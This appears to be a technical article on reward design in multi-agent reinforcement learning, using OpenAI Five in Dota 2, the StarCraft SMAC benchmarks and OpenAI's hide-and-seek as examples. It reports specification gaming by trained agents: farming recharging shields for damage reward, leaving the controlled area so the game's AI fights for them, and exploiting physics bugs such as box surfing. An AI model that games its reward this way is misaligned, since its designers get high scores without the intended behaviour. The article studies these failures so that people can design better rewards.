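An item called Divine Rapier caused problems in Rerun. It drops when its owner dies, and either side can pick it up. As the agents began to use it, their reward and rating both fell, and OpenAI had to ban it. The item caused no such problems in the original run. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they had introduced it there only after τ reached 1, but they did not test the explanation.

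Sheever, a Dota commentator who played alongside OpenAI Five's heroes in a cooperative match, told OpenAI that one of them had given its life for her. This is consistent with a high τ, but a single anecdote is weak evidence, and the hero may have died by mistake.

### The lazy agent

A fully shared reward can also discourage an agent from acting. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem and explains it with a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals. Suppose one player scores from 30 percent of its shots and the other from 10 percent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it as good as its partner.

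Both players might eventually get more reward if both could shoot well, so the shared reward ranks the outcomes correctly. The problem is that they must go through a period of lower reward to reach the better outcome.

Sunehag and colleagues saw the problem in experiments with two agents in small mazes. When a single learner chose the actions of both agents, it sometimes settled on a policy in which one was active and the other idle. Giving each agent its own learner led to a different fault. In a task called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when it delivered it. The agents saw only a few squares around them, so one could receive 5 points for a delivery it had not seen and attribute them to whatever it was doing at the time.

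Their remedy keeps the shared reward but changes how the agents learn from it. Each agent i has a network that produces a value Q̃ᵢ for each of its actions from its own observation history. Training adjusts the networks together so that Q̃₁ + Q̃₂ predicts the team's return. In Fetch, the two agents learned distinct values without any individual reward, and an agent's own value rose as it approached a delivery. Across seven tasks, with ten training runs each, this method did much better than a single learner or two separate ones.

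It did not always prevent laziness. In a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, one agent still became idle unless the two shared network weights, because agents with the same policy cannot easily settle into a pattern where one works and the other idles. OpenAI Five's heroes also shared weights, which may have made idleness less likely. Sharing weights can hurt performance when agents need different roles, as it did in a task where one agent earned ten times as much as the other for the same apple.

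### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed an older answer, which is to pay each agent for the difference it makes. Let G be the team's score, aᵢ agent i's action and a₋ᵢ everyone else's actions. Choose a default action c, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches from aᵢ to another action aᵢ′, the second term stays the same, because it does not contain agent i's choice. The change in its reward is therefore

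G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

which is exactly the change in the team's score. An agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Whatever its teammates earn independently of it appears in both terms and cancels, so their good and bad luck no longer obscures the effect of its action.

Suppose a tower falls if at least three of five heroes attack it, and its fall adds 10 to the team's reward. Each hero that gathers gold elsewhere adds 1, and a hero that does nothing adds 0.

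| Heroes attacking | Team score | Difference reward of an attacker | Difference reward of a gatherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | (none) |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

When all five heroes attack, the tower would still fall if any one of them left, so each attacker receives 0. A hero that leaves to gather gold receives 1, and the team score also rises by 1. With exactly three attackers, the tower falls only if all of them stay, so each receives 10. If one left, its reward would drop to 1 and the team score would fall from 12 to 3. The three attackers receive 30 in total, although the tower is worth only 10, because a difference reward measures an agent's effect on the team score rather than its share of it.

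A simpler scheme that gave a reward of 10 to every hero present when the tower fell would keep all five heroes there, since each would get 10 for attacking and only 1 for gathering gold.

Difference rewards keep the equilibria of the shared reward, including the bad ones. If all five heroes gather gold, the team scores 5 and each hero's reward is 1. A hero that attacks alone achieves nothing and its reward drops to 0, so no hero switches. To reach the score of 12, three heroes must switch to attacking together.

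The larger obstacle is working out G for an action the agent did not take. This is simple arithmetic in the tower example, but in a game of Dota, removing a hero from one fight could change the next ten minutes of play. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards are easy to learn from but can be impractical because the designer needs to know the state of the whole system.

### Estimating each agent's contribution

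Most recent methods leave the reward unchanged and have the learning algorithm estimate each agent's contribution. They use the advantage, which measures how much better an action's outcome is than the outcome otherwise expected. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, point out that MAPPO, a popular algorithm for cooperative tasks, computes one advantage for all agents. A hero that stood still during a successful attack gets the same encouragement as the attackers.

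An earlier algorithm, COMA, uses a close relative of the difference reward. If Q(s, a) is the team's expected return when the agents take the joint action a in state s, agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) Q(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the actions aᵢ′ that agent i could have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy πᵢ. The agent's own average behaviour replaces the default action c. In the tower example, take one of four attackers and suppose it attacks or gathers gold with equal probability. The team would score 11 in the first case and 12 in the second, for an average of 11.5. Attacking has an advantage of −0.5, and training makes it less likely.

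Kim and colleagues tested several such estimates in a simulated battle that required three units to cooperate. One unit stopped acting with a probability of 5 percent, and they measured how far its advantage fell below its teammates'. Under the MAPPO approach this gap is always zero. Their own method, which compares each agent's actions as COMA does but uses rewards from many later steps, produced the largest gap and performed best. COMA produced a larger gap than another method, DAE, but won far fewer battles than DAE or the MAPPO approach. Kim and colleagues attribute this to COMA's reliance on one-step estimates, which are prone to large errors. Identifying the responsible agent helps little if the return is poorly estimated. The test favours methods built to detect an idle unit, and many real teams have far more than three units.

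Other researchers still add individual rewards. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for choosing actions close to those recommended by rules representing human knowledge. Under one rule in a combat task, a unit should move when its health is low or it cannot attack. The method learned faster than the alternatives they tried on two benchmarks where rewards are rare. They also warned that mixing individual and team rewards can change what agents pursue and lead to behaviour that does not serve the team. In Dota, for example, a permanent reward for retreating at low health would have discouraged one of OpenAI Five's skills. Human players are often cautious when their hero's health is low, but Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five judged very well when an attack by a weakened hero was worth the risk.

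### Lengthening the horizon

OpenAI raised the discount factor γ, as well as τ, during training. Berner and colleagues express γ as a horizon in game time, H = 0.133/(1 − γ) seconds, which is the effective horizon in steps multiplied by the length of a step. In the main run, the horizon rose from one minute at the start to 14 minutes at the end.

| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away |
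|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (start of the main run) | 0.9978 | 0.000045 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 0.036 |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 0.19 |
| 14 minutes (end of the main run) | 0.99984 | 0.49 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.85 |

The 5 points for a win ten minutes away are worth less than one unit of gold now with the one-minute horizon, but about 400 units at the start of a game with the 14-minute horizon. In June 2018, a few days before the main run began, OpenAI (2018) described an earlier run in which γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997. It gave these values as half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes, which correspond to horizons of about 1.1 and 7.4 minutes.

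The scaling by game time acts as a further discount on all rewards except the one for winning, since it shrinks them by 40 percent for every ten minutes of delay. When the discount factor gives a 14-minute horizon, the scaling shortens it to about eight minutes for gold, kills and towers, while the reward for winning keeps the full 14.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking an agent trained at three minutes and continuing its training with several different values. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested, between six and twelve minutes, though the gains shrank towards the end of that range. Because the experiment started from a skilled agent, it does not show that a long horizon would have helped from the beginning, and OpenAI did not expect unskilled agents to plan that far ahead. Rerun surpassed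 OpenAI Five with a six-minute horizon, so the last increase, to 14 minutes, was apparently not essential.

Agents trained with a short horizon may not learn that a habit hurts them later. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases and fought anyone who came. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random during training and subtracting 0.15 from their reward for every second spent in the wrong one. A later comparison of training with and without this penalty found little benefit, so it may have been unnecessary.

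OpenAI also tried removing the shaped reward. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing needs a long horizon, because with a three-minute horizon, a win at the end of a 45-minute game would have a weight of only 0.0000003 at the start. With a one-hour horizon, such an agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the roughly 105 of a program with hand-written rules. It learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward and was weaker early in the game. In an earlier one-against-one version of Dota, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing took about ten times as long to learn and reached a rating of 70, against 90 for the best agent. The shaped reward mainly sped up learning, at least up to a moderate level of skill. No one ran the comparison at the scale of the final system.

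### What the matches show about the reward

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Winning is the purpose of the game, so this result is meaningful whether or not the shaped reward was a good proxy for winning. It shows that the reward was good enough, given an enormous amount of training and restricted rules, but not that the individual weights were right.

OpenAI reported that the code that beat amateur teams in 2018 contained a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25. Berner and colleagues later found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered version. They believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward hardly changed.

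The final version also played a restricted game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and no items that let a player control several units at once. Fixed rules determined what to buy and which abilities to improve. This made gold a safer proxy than if the agents had chosen their own purchases, because it was spent on useful equipment and they could not waste it.

Choosing heroes is part of the contest, and OpenAI Five had trained on huge numbers of games with those 17. In the first game against OG, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after the humans chose their first hero, before play began. The estimate came from self-play and may not have held against people, but a bad line-up could certainly make the system lose. In August 2018, OpenAI let an audience choose the system's heroes for one match, and it lost after estimating its chance of winning at 2.9 percent.

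After beating OG, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days to see whether players could exploit it consistently. The system won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of its wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play began, and excluding those it still won 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. A repeated win may mean that a team found a weakness it could use again, though a very strong team could also win twice by ordinary play.

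Even a proven weakness might not be caused by the reward. When a test player kept beating the earlier one-against-one agent, OpenAI increased the random variation in the units' health, speed and other properties during training, and the player began to lose.

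## StarCraft: damage rewards, and what a win rate measures

Most research groups could not afford to train a system on the scale of OpenAI Five, so they compare cooperative algorithms on much smaller tasks. For years the most popular of these tasks have been short battles from the strategy game StarCraft II.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that keeps the fighting from StarCraft but leaves out gathering resources and building armies. It has 14 scenarios, each a battle between two armies. In one army, a separate learning agent controls each unit. Each agent sees other units only within a distance of 9 and can attack enemies only within a distance of 6. The game's built-in AI, a fixed script, controls the other army. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The score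 is the win rate, the share of battles that the agents win.

One scenario, 3s_vs_5z, pits three Stalkers against five Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots must get close to attack but have the advantage once they do. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating so that the Zealots chase them and shooting whenever the gap is large enough. This takes at least 100 time steps. Both sides belong to the Protoss race, whose units have shields. An attacker must remove a unit's shield before it can reduce the unit's health, and the shield recharges if the unit takes no damage for a while.

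### How damage can pay more than victory

SMAC offers a sparse reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. By default it uses a shaped reward, which Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use in every scenario so that comparisons are fair. The whole team receives 1 point per point of damage it deals, 10 per kill and 200 for winning. The team loses nothing when its own units are damaged or die, although *UneVEn* (2020) describes optional penalties for this. The code then divides the reward by the largest total the designers expected and multiplies it by 20.

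A Zealot in the standard game has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. The maximum for 3s_vs_5z is therefore a round number:

| Source of reward | Points | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the health and shields of five Zealots | 750 | 15 |
| Killing five Zealots | 50 | 1 |
| Winning | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

Victory makes up a fifth of the total reward. A team that kills four Zealots and leaves the fifth with one point of health collects 789 points, or 15.8 after scaling, but has a win rate of zero. This is reasonable for a shaped reward, because agents need to learn that nearly winning is better than achieving nothing.

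The problem is that shields recharge, so a team can collect points for removing the same shield repeatedly. Each full recharge makes another 50 points available, so four recharges are worth as much as the victory bonus. If all five Zealots recharge fully, removing their shields again is worth 250 points. A team could even score more without winning than a team that simply wins, which gets 1,000 points. If the team kills four Zealots and removes the fifth one's shield, it has 690 points. Letting that shield recharge and removing it seven more times brings the total to 1,040.

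Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents did learn to exploit the shields. He said the agents repeatedly let Protoss enemies recover and then damaged them again, instead of finishing them off when they had the chance. He gave no figures for how often this happened or how much reward it brought.

Discounting makes the cycle less attractive than these totals suggest. Samvelyan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. Suppose one Zealot remains, with full health and no shield, and the team can kill it almost at once. Doing so earns 310 points: 100 for the damage to its health, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win. If the team first waits d steps for the shield to recharge, the total rises to 360, but its discounted value is 360 × 0.99ᵈ. Waiting is better only if the recharge takes fewer than 15 steps.

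Earlier in the battle, when a kill does not yet bring victory, the team chooses between 110 points now and 160 later. Waiting is the better choice if the recharge takes at most 37 steps and the delay does no harm elsewhere. A team that has not yet learned to kill Zealots loses nothing by waiting.

Discounting also reduces the value of the victory bonus at the start of a battle. In 3s_vs_5z, a win at least 100 steps later is worth at most 73 of its 200 points at the start. In corridor, where six Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings, the time limit is 400 steps, according to d4marl's software documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*. A win at the last moment would be worth less than 4 points at the start.

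### Counting a recharge

The reward for a recharge depends on what the code does when an enemy's shield rises. The table compares three possible rules for one full recharge of a Zealot's shield, assuming nothing else changes in the same steps.

| Rule | While the shield recharges | When the team removes it again | Total | Recharges equal to a victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract rises from the reward | −50 | 50 | 0 | None |
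| Count only falls | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Count the size of any change | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2 |

The first rule resembles potential-based shaping in that a gain and the loss that reverses it cancel, apart from discounting. They do not cancel under the second rule, which the earlier calculations assumed. Under the third rule, the team earns reward even while the enemy recovers.

Dharna and colleagues report that SMAC's developers patched the exploit but do not describe the patch. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a faster reimplementation of SMAC, notes that the total reward in SMAC may exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. This could not happen if the code subtracted every increase in enemy health and shields in full, because the total damage reward could then never exceed the enemies' initial health and shields.

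SMAC's public code appears to use a version of the third rule by default. It adds up the changes in all enemies' health and shields, adds any bonus for kills, and takes the absolute value of the total. If one Zealot loses 10 points while others regain 4, the team receives 6. If nobody takes damage and the Zealots regain 4, the team receives 4. Taking the absolute value prevents negative rewards, but it also increases the reward for waiting for a recharge. In the example with one Zealot left, waiting could be worthwhile for a recharge of up to 29 steps instead of 14, if the shield recovered at a steady rate from the start.

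A team that collects shield damage and never wins would have a win rate of zero in SMAC, but its average return could still be high. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers usually score SMAC by win rate but SMAClite by average return, and it takes a return of 20 to mean that the team defeated the enemy. Where shields can recharge for extra reward, a return of 20 could also come from the seven-recharge strategy or from a mix of wins and losses.

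### Handing the battle to the game

Agents also found an exploit that did not depend on rewards for damage. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first SMAC experiments without reward shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. StarCraft II's own AI then took over their units and fought well. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they looked at the behaviour.

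The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. They could have penalised agents for leaving instead, but the sparse reward already described the goal correctly. The environment was at fault because it let a policy collect the reward for what the built-in AI did.

The win rate would not have revealed this exploit, because the team was destroying the enemy and its score rose as it would for a team that had learned to fight. A gap between the return and the win rate can reveal shield farming, but to find out who is controlling the units, someone has to watch a battle or record the commands.

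In the ordinary game, the built-in AI makes an idle unit fight back when an enemy attacks it. For the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also switched this off for the agents' units, so that the agents would have to find their own tactics, but left it on for the enemy units.

### How SMAC measures the win rate

Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles without exploratory moves. They trained each algorithm five times and took the median win rate across the runs. Their final table gives the highest of these medians from the last 250,000 steps of training, so each figure is the best of about 25 measurements.

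Choosing the highest of 25 medians inflates the result. Suppose all five teams have a true win rate of 50 percent throughout that period. Chance would move the result of a 32-battle test by about 9 percentage points in either direction, and the median of five such tests by about 5. The highest of 25 medians would then average around 59 percent. This raises the scores of all the algorithms, but small differences between them are still hard to interpret.

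The four main algorithms tested on 3s_vs_5z were VDN, QMIX, IQL and COMA. VDN, by Sunehag and colleagues, adds up the agents' values. QMIX combines the values with a neural network, constrained so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. IQL trains each agent separately. VDN's win rate was 91 percent, QMIX's 87, IQL's 45 and COMA's 0. The difference between VDN and QMIX could easily be luck, but the gap between those two and IQL is much too large for that.

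A win rate also means little unless we know how well a simple strategy does. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a program that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then attacks the next. It never won 3s_vs_5z, but it won 90 percent of battles in 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots face an identical army. IQL won 75 percent there, and COMA won 43 percent. The program had the advantage of seeing the whole map. Even so, a learning algorithm that wins 90 percent of battles in 2s3z may have learned only to concentrate its fire.

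### Winning without looking

By 2022, algorithms won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined whether agents needed to look at the battle to win. SMAC's designers wanted to test decisions made with partial information, and each agent receives a detailed list of the units around it. But the armies in each scenario always had the same units and started in the same places.

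If the starting state never varies and actions always have the same effects, a fixed plan can be as good as any other policy. Each agent would follow a set list of actions, such as moving east at step 1 and attacking enemy 3 at step 12. The battle would unfold the same way every time, so the agents could infer everything in their observations from the step number. Researchers call such a plan an open-loop policy, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which uses observations.

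Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop agents using MAPPO and QMIX. The open-loop agents observed only the time step and their own identity. The closed-loop agents received the usual observations plus the time step, so that the open-loop agents would have no advantage. During training, both kinds could use information about the full state of the battle, as is normal in SMAC. Ellis and colleagues tried open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

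| Result of open-loop training | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO does as well as with full observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO wins often, but clearly less than with full observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learns nothing, but QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither learns a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Across all the maps, open-loop policies did significantly worse than closed-loop ones, so observations did help. But open-loop policies succeeded on some maps, including 27m_vs_30m, a battle of 27 Marines against 30 that the best algorithm in 2019 had won only 49 percent of the time. This map seems hard largely because a good sequence of actions is difficult to discover, and much less because agents have to respond to what the enemy does.

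The open-loop agents could probably still react to the battle somewhat, because some reaction was built into the environment. SMAC gives the learning algorithm a list of available actions and prevents an agent from choosing to attack an enemy out of range. With this restriction, an agent that gave most of its probability to attacking and some to moving would advance until an enemy came within range. Ellis and colleagues removed the restriction only in a later experiment. The game also makes a short-range unit walk up to a distant enemy when ordered to attack it.

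In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the time step alone, the values that trained QMIX teams assigned to their situation at each step. Its typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average value for most of an episode, rising to about 15 percent at its peak. They conclude that the observations barely affect the values. But the values could also be predictable from the time step if a team used its observations to win every battle in the same way. The open-loop experiment is stronger evidence because it measured how often teams won without those observations.

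The two tests show that a high win rate on a map where an agent could win without full observations is not evidence that it reacts to the enemy. They don't show that ordinary SMAC agents ignore what they see, because an agent with full observations may use them even on such a map.

### Random teams and starting positions

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to make fixed plans fail. Before each battle, the environment draws each team's units at random from three types, with fixed probabilities. Teams of the same size get the same units. If the enemy team is larger, the environment draws its extra units from the same distribution.

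Starting positions vary too. In some battles, the agents' units start at random points on one side of the map and the enemy's positions mirror them. In others, the agents' units start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Ellis and colleagues also replaced SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit's true ranges in StarCraft II, but set a minimum attack range of 2.

An agent now has to observe which unit it controls and where that unit is. In the same study, an open-loop policy trained with MAPPO failed to learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map, including those where closed-loop agents won often. After 10 million training steps, the closed-loop algorithms won roughly half their battles against equal armies and far fewer against larger ones, especially with 20 units against 23.

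SMACv2 makes its random draws with the same probabilities in training and testing, so it tests whether agents can handle new combinations of familiar units. This is a narrower skill than adapting to units or tactics they have never seen.

The changes did less to make partial information matter. IPPO, a version of MAPPO that does not use the full state during training, performed almost identically to MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues argue that hidden information matters only if one agent has it and another needs it but cannot work it out alone. In SMAC, agents rarely need information from each other, because they see further than they shoot and the enemy starts nearby.

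They therefore added a harder version in which the first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range, while each teammate has only a probability p of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. Six agents fight five enemies, and the restriction on attacks is removed because it could reveal which enemies are in range. At p = 1, where every agent can see every enemy in range, the algorithms came close to solving the task in several cases. At p = 0 they struggled to reach modest win rates, and they did little better at p = 0.5. Even a perfect team might do worse with less information, so the gap in win rates does not measure how badly the agents communicate.

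### Learning to beat one script

SMACv2 still uses the built-in opponent. According to *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a script in each map orders all enemy units to attack towards the agents' starting point. On the way, each unit attacks nearby agents and switches targets according to a "hate value", an internal score used to choose which agent to attack.

If the agents hide, the enemy units can reach the starting point, find nobody to attack and stay there. The agents can then attack them one at a time. Deng and colleagues say that many learning algorithms win the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way. Open-loop policies failed on this map and three others, so agents may need their observations to win on it and still learn a strategy that works only against the enemy's script.

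Another trick works in 2m_vs_1z, where two Marines face one Zealot. The scripted Zealot chases whichever Marine is attacking it, so the Marines can take turns shooting and keep it running between them. In SMAC-Hard, the Zealot chases one Marine throughout the battle, so that Marine has to keep running while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms that Deng and colleagues trained there won any test battles.

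The first test of how much a more varied opponent matters used 10m_vs_11m, where 10 Marines face 11. One enemy script attacked the nearest agent, another attacked the weakest, and a mixed opponent chose between the two scripts at random. QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat either script nearly every time within 2 million steps. Against the mixed opponent, QMIX won 36.88 percent of battles and MAPPO won 39.38 percent.

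The two scripts call for opposite responses. If the enemy attacks the nearest agent, a badly damaged Marine should retreat behind its teammates, but if the enemy attacks the weakest, the Marine should come forward and draw fire while the others shoot. Against the mixture, the agents must first work out which script they face. Deng and colleagues present the drop in win rate as an illustration of overfitting, but these teams had trained against the mixture, so their low win rates show only that the mixture was harder to learn in the time available.

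SMAC-Hard extends the idea to 23 scenarios. A group of language models planned tactics, wrote them as programs and revised them after simulated battles. The environment chooses among these scripts at random. Deng and colleagues trained some agents against the varied scripts and others against SMAC's original opponent, all for 10 million steps. The second group faced the new scripts only in evaluation, so its results are the direct test of overfitting. The table gives win rates against the new scripts, in percent.

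| Scenario | QMIX, trained on new scripts | QMIX, trained on original | MAPPO, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 41 | 5 | 87 | 12 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 28 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79 | 62 | 97 | 34 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99 | 34 | 99 | 41 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |

In 12 of the 23 scenarios, none of the four algorithms trained on the original opponent won any test battles against the new scripts, though most of these algorithms win nearly every battle in the original SMAC. On 10m_vs_11m, four of the five algorithms trained on the new scripts won more than half their battles, so the new scripts could be beaten in that scenario.

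Results were better in the Stalker scenarios. Deng and colleagues suggest that three Stalkers can beat three of SMAC's original Zealots by attacking aggressively, but need proper kiting to beat five. They also think kiting works against other scripts. The results for two of the four algorithms fit this explanation well. QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, won 36 percent of games against three Zealots, 51 percent against four and 86 percent against five, and MAPPO's win rate also rose. But QMIX did best against four, and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, won 37 percent against three and no games against four or five. In 3s_vs_5z, QMIX did better after training on the original opponent than after training on the new scripts, which suggests that varied opponents can make a useful skill slower to learn.

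Part of the collapse may have other causes. In 2s_vs_1sc, two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a defensive structure that normally stays in one place and has few tactics to vary, yet all four algorithms fell to zero there. SMAC-Hard also changed the map files, switched off the built-in attack routine and rewrote the code that carries out both sides' actions, and the trained agents may have depended on some detail of the old system. Running them in the new environment against the original script would separate the effect of these changes from that of the new opponent. The tricks that Deng and colleagues saw in recorded battles support their claim that agents exploit the fixed opponent, but the agents' skill probably depended on it less than the zeros suggest.

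### What recent studies report

SMAC is still in use, partly because training on it takes little compute. Each of Samvelyan and colleagues' training runs took 8 to 16 hours on an ordinary graphics card. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives the reward as damage plus 10 for each kill and 200 for victory.

Other studies use similar names for different rewards. In SMAC's original sparse setting, agents receive only 1 for winning or −1 for losing. Wu and colleagues also call their reward "sparse", but it gives 10 for each enemy killed and nothing for damage. In 3s_vs_5z, their agents could receive five rewards in a battle where the original setting gives one. Success with one sparse reward therefore does not imply success with the other.

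Rewarding kills alone removes the shield exploit, since each Zealot can die only once. But this reward can still rank teams differently than the win rate does. A team that loses every battle but always kills four of the five Zealots earns 40 points per battle, while a team that wins half its battles and kills no Zealots in the rest averages 25.

SMAX, a simplified version of these battles that runs without the StarCraft II engine, splits its maximum return equally between damage and victory, whereas victory makes up only a fifth in 3s_vs_5z. If units do not regain lost health, a SMAX team that never wins can earn at most half the maximum.

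Whether the win rate tests general skill also depends on the starting positions and the opponent, so none of these reward changes is enough on its own. SMAC's 14 scenarios had different armies and terrain, but all of them had fixed starting positions and the same kind of scripted enemy. Ellis and colleagues cite a survey by Gorsane and others, which found that papers on multi-agent learning at leading conferences most often used a single benchmark and relied on its many scenarios for variety. They recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible.

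## Hide-and-seek: a win-or-lose reward in a flawed simulator

Agents in football, Dota 2 and StarCraft received shaped rewards for steps towards winning, and some pursued those rewards for their own sake. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used almost no shaping in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the seekers could see a hider. The agents learned to build shelters and climb ramps without any reward for doing so. They also learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

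### The game and its reward

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. They play in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 40 percent (96 steps) is a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each later step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If all the hiders stay out of sight for the remaining 144 steps, each earns 144 before discounting. An agent that leaves the 18-metre square around the play area gets −10.

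A hider that starts building at step 1 receives no reward for it until step 97, so the discount factor has to be high. Baker and colleagues used γ = 0.998, which gives an effective horizon of 500 steps. Viewed from the start of the episode, the first reward after the preparation phase is discounted to 83 percent of its value.

### Six strategies

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
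| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building shelters out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters from a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | After box surfing |

The hiders first learned to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers responded by dragging a ramp to the shelter and jumping in. The hiders then used the preparation phase to move the ramps far away and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

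But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to bring a box to the ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, ride it across the floor to the shelter and jump in. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well, which took time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

With the standard training set-up, the agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to learn to lock the ramps. At that rate, 380 million episodes would take about four days. Researchers who stopped after two days would have reported four strategies and probably never learned that surfing was possible. With much smaller training batches, the agents never learned to lock the ramps.

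### What was wrong with the physics

In the simulator, a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move across the floor with it. The "move" action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground, without applying an opposite force to the object beneath it. Because grabbing tied the agent to the box, the box moved too. An equal and opposite force on whatever the agent stood on would have prevented this. A real person cannot move a box while standing on it by gripping and pulling, because the pull on the box and the push of their feet cancel.

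According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders exploited a different flaw by pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Physics engines calculate contacts in short time steps and push overlapping objects apart, but a hard push into a corner can make that correction fail. Removing the ramp was better for the hiders than locking it, since a seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box. In a simpler version of the game with fixed inner walls, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside.

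The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, lists a third trick in which seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

### Running away for ever

An earlier exploit did not depend on an error in the contact physics. Dharna and colleagues report that the first versions of the play area had no boundary. In their account, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The 2019 accounts are less extreme. Packt Hub's summary describes the hiders running with a box, and only in rare cases, and Baker and colleagues also mention boxes. The early versions may have differed from the later ones, or the story may have been exaggerated in retelling.

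In either version, the reward matched the goal, because the hiders were out of sight. The fault was in the environment, which gave them unlimited space. The designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving, which Dharna and colleagues interpret as a backup in case agents got past the walls. The penalty works only if it applies at every step an agent spends outside. If it applied only once per agent, hiders who stayed out of sight throughout would still earn 134.

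The same problem arises in simple tag, a chase from the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, a set of small two-dimensional tasks. By default, three pursuers chase one faster agent, which loses 10 for each collision with a pursuer. On an endless plane it could simply outrun them. The documentation, Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, gives a penalty b(x) for leaving the area, where x is the agent's distance from the centre along one axis:

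- b(x) = 0 if x < 0.9
- b(x) = 10(x − 0.9) if 0.9 ≤ x < 1
- b(x) = min(e^(2x − 2), 10) if x ≥ 1

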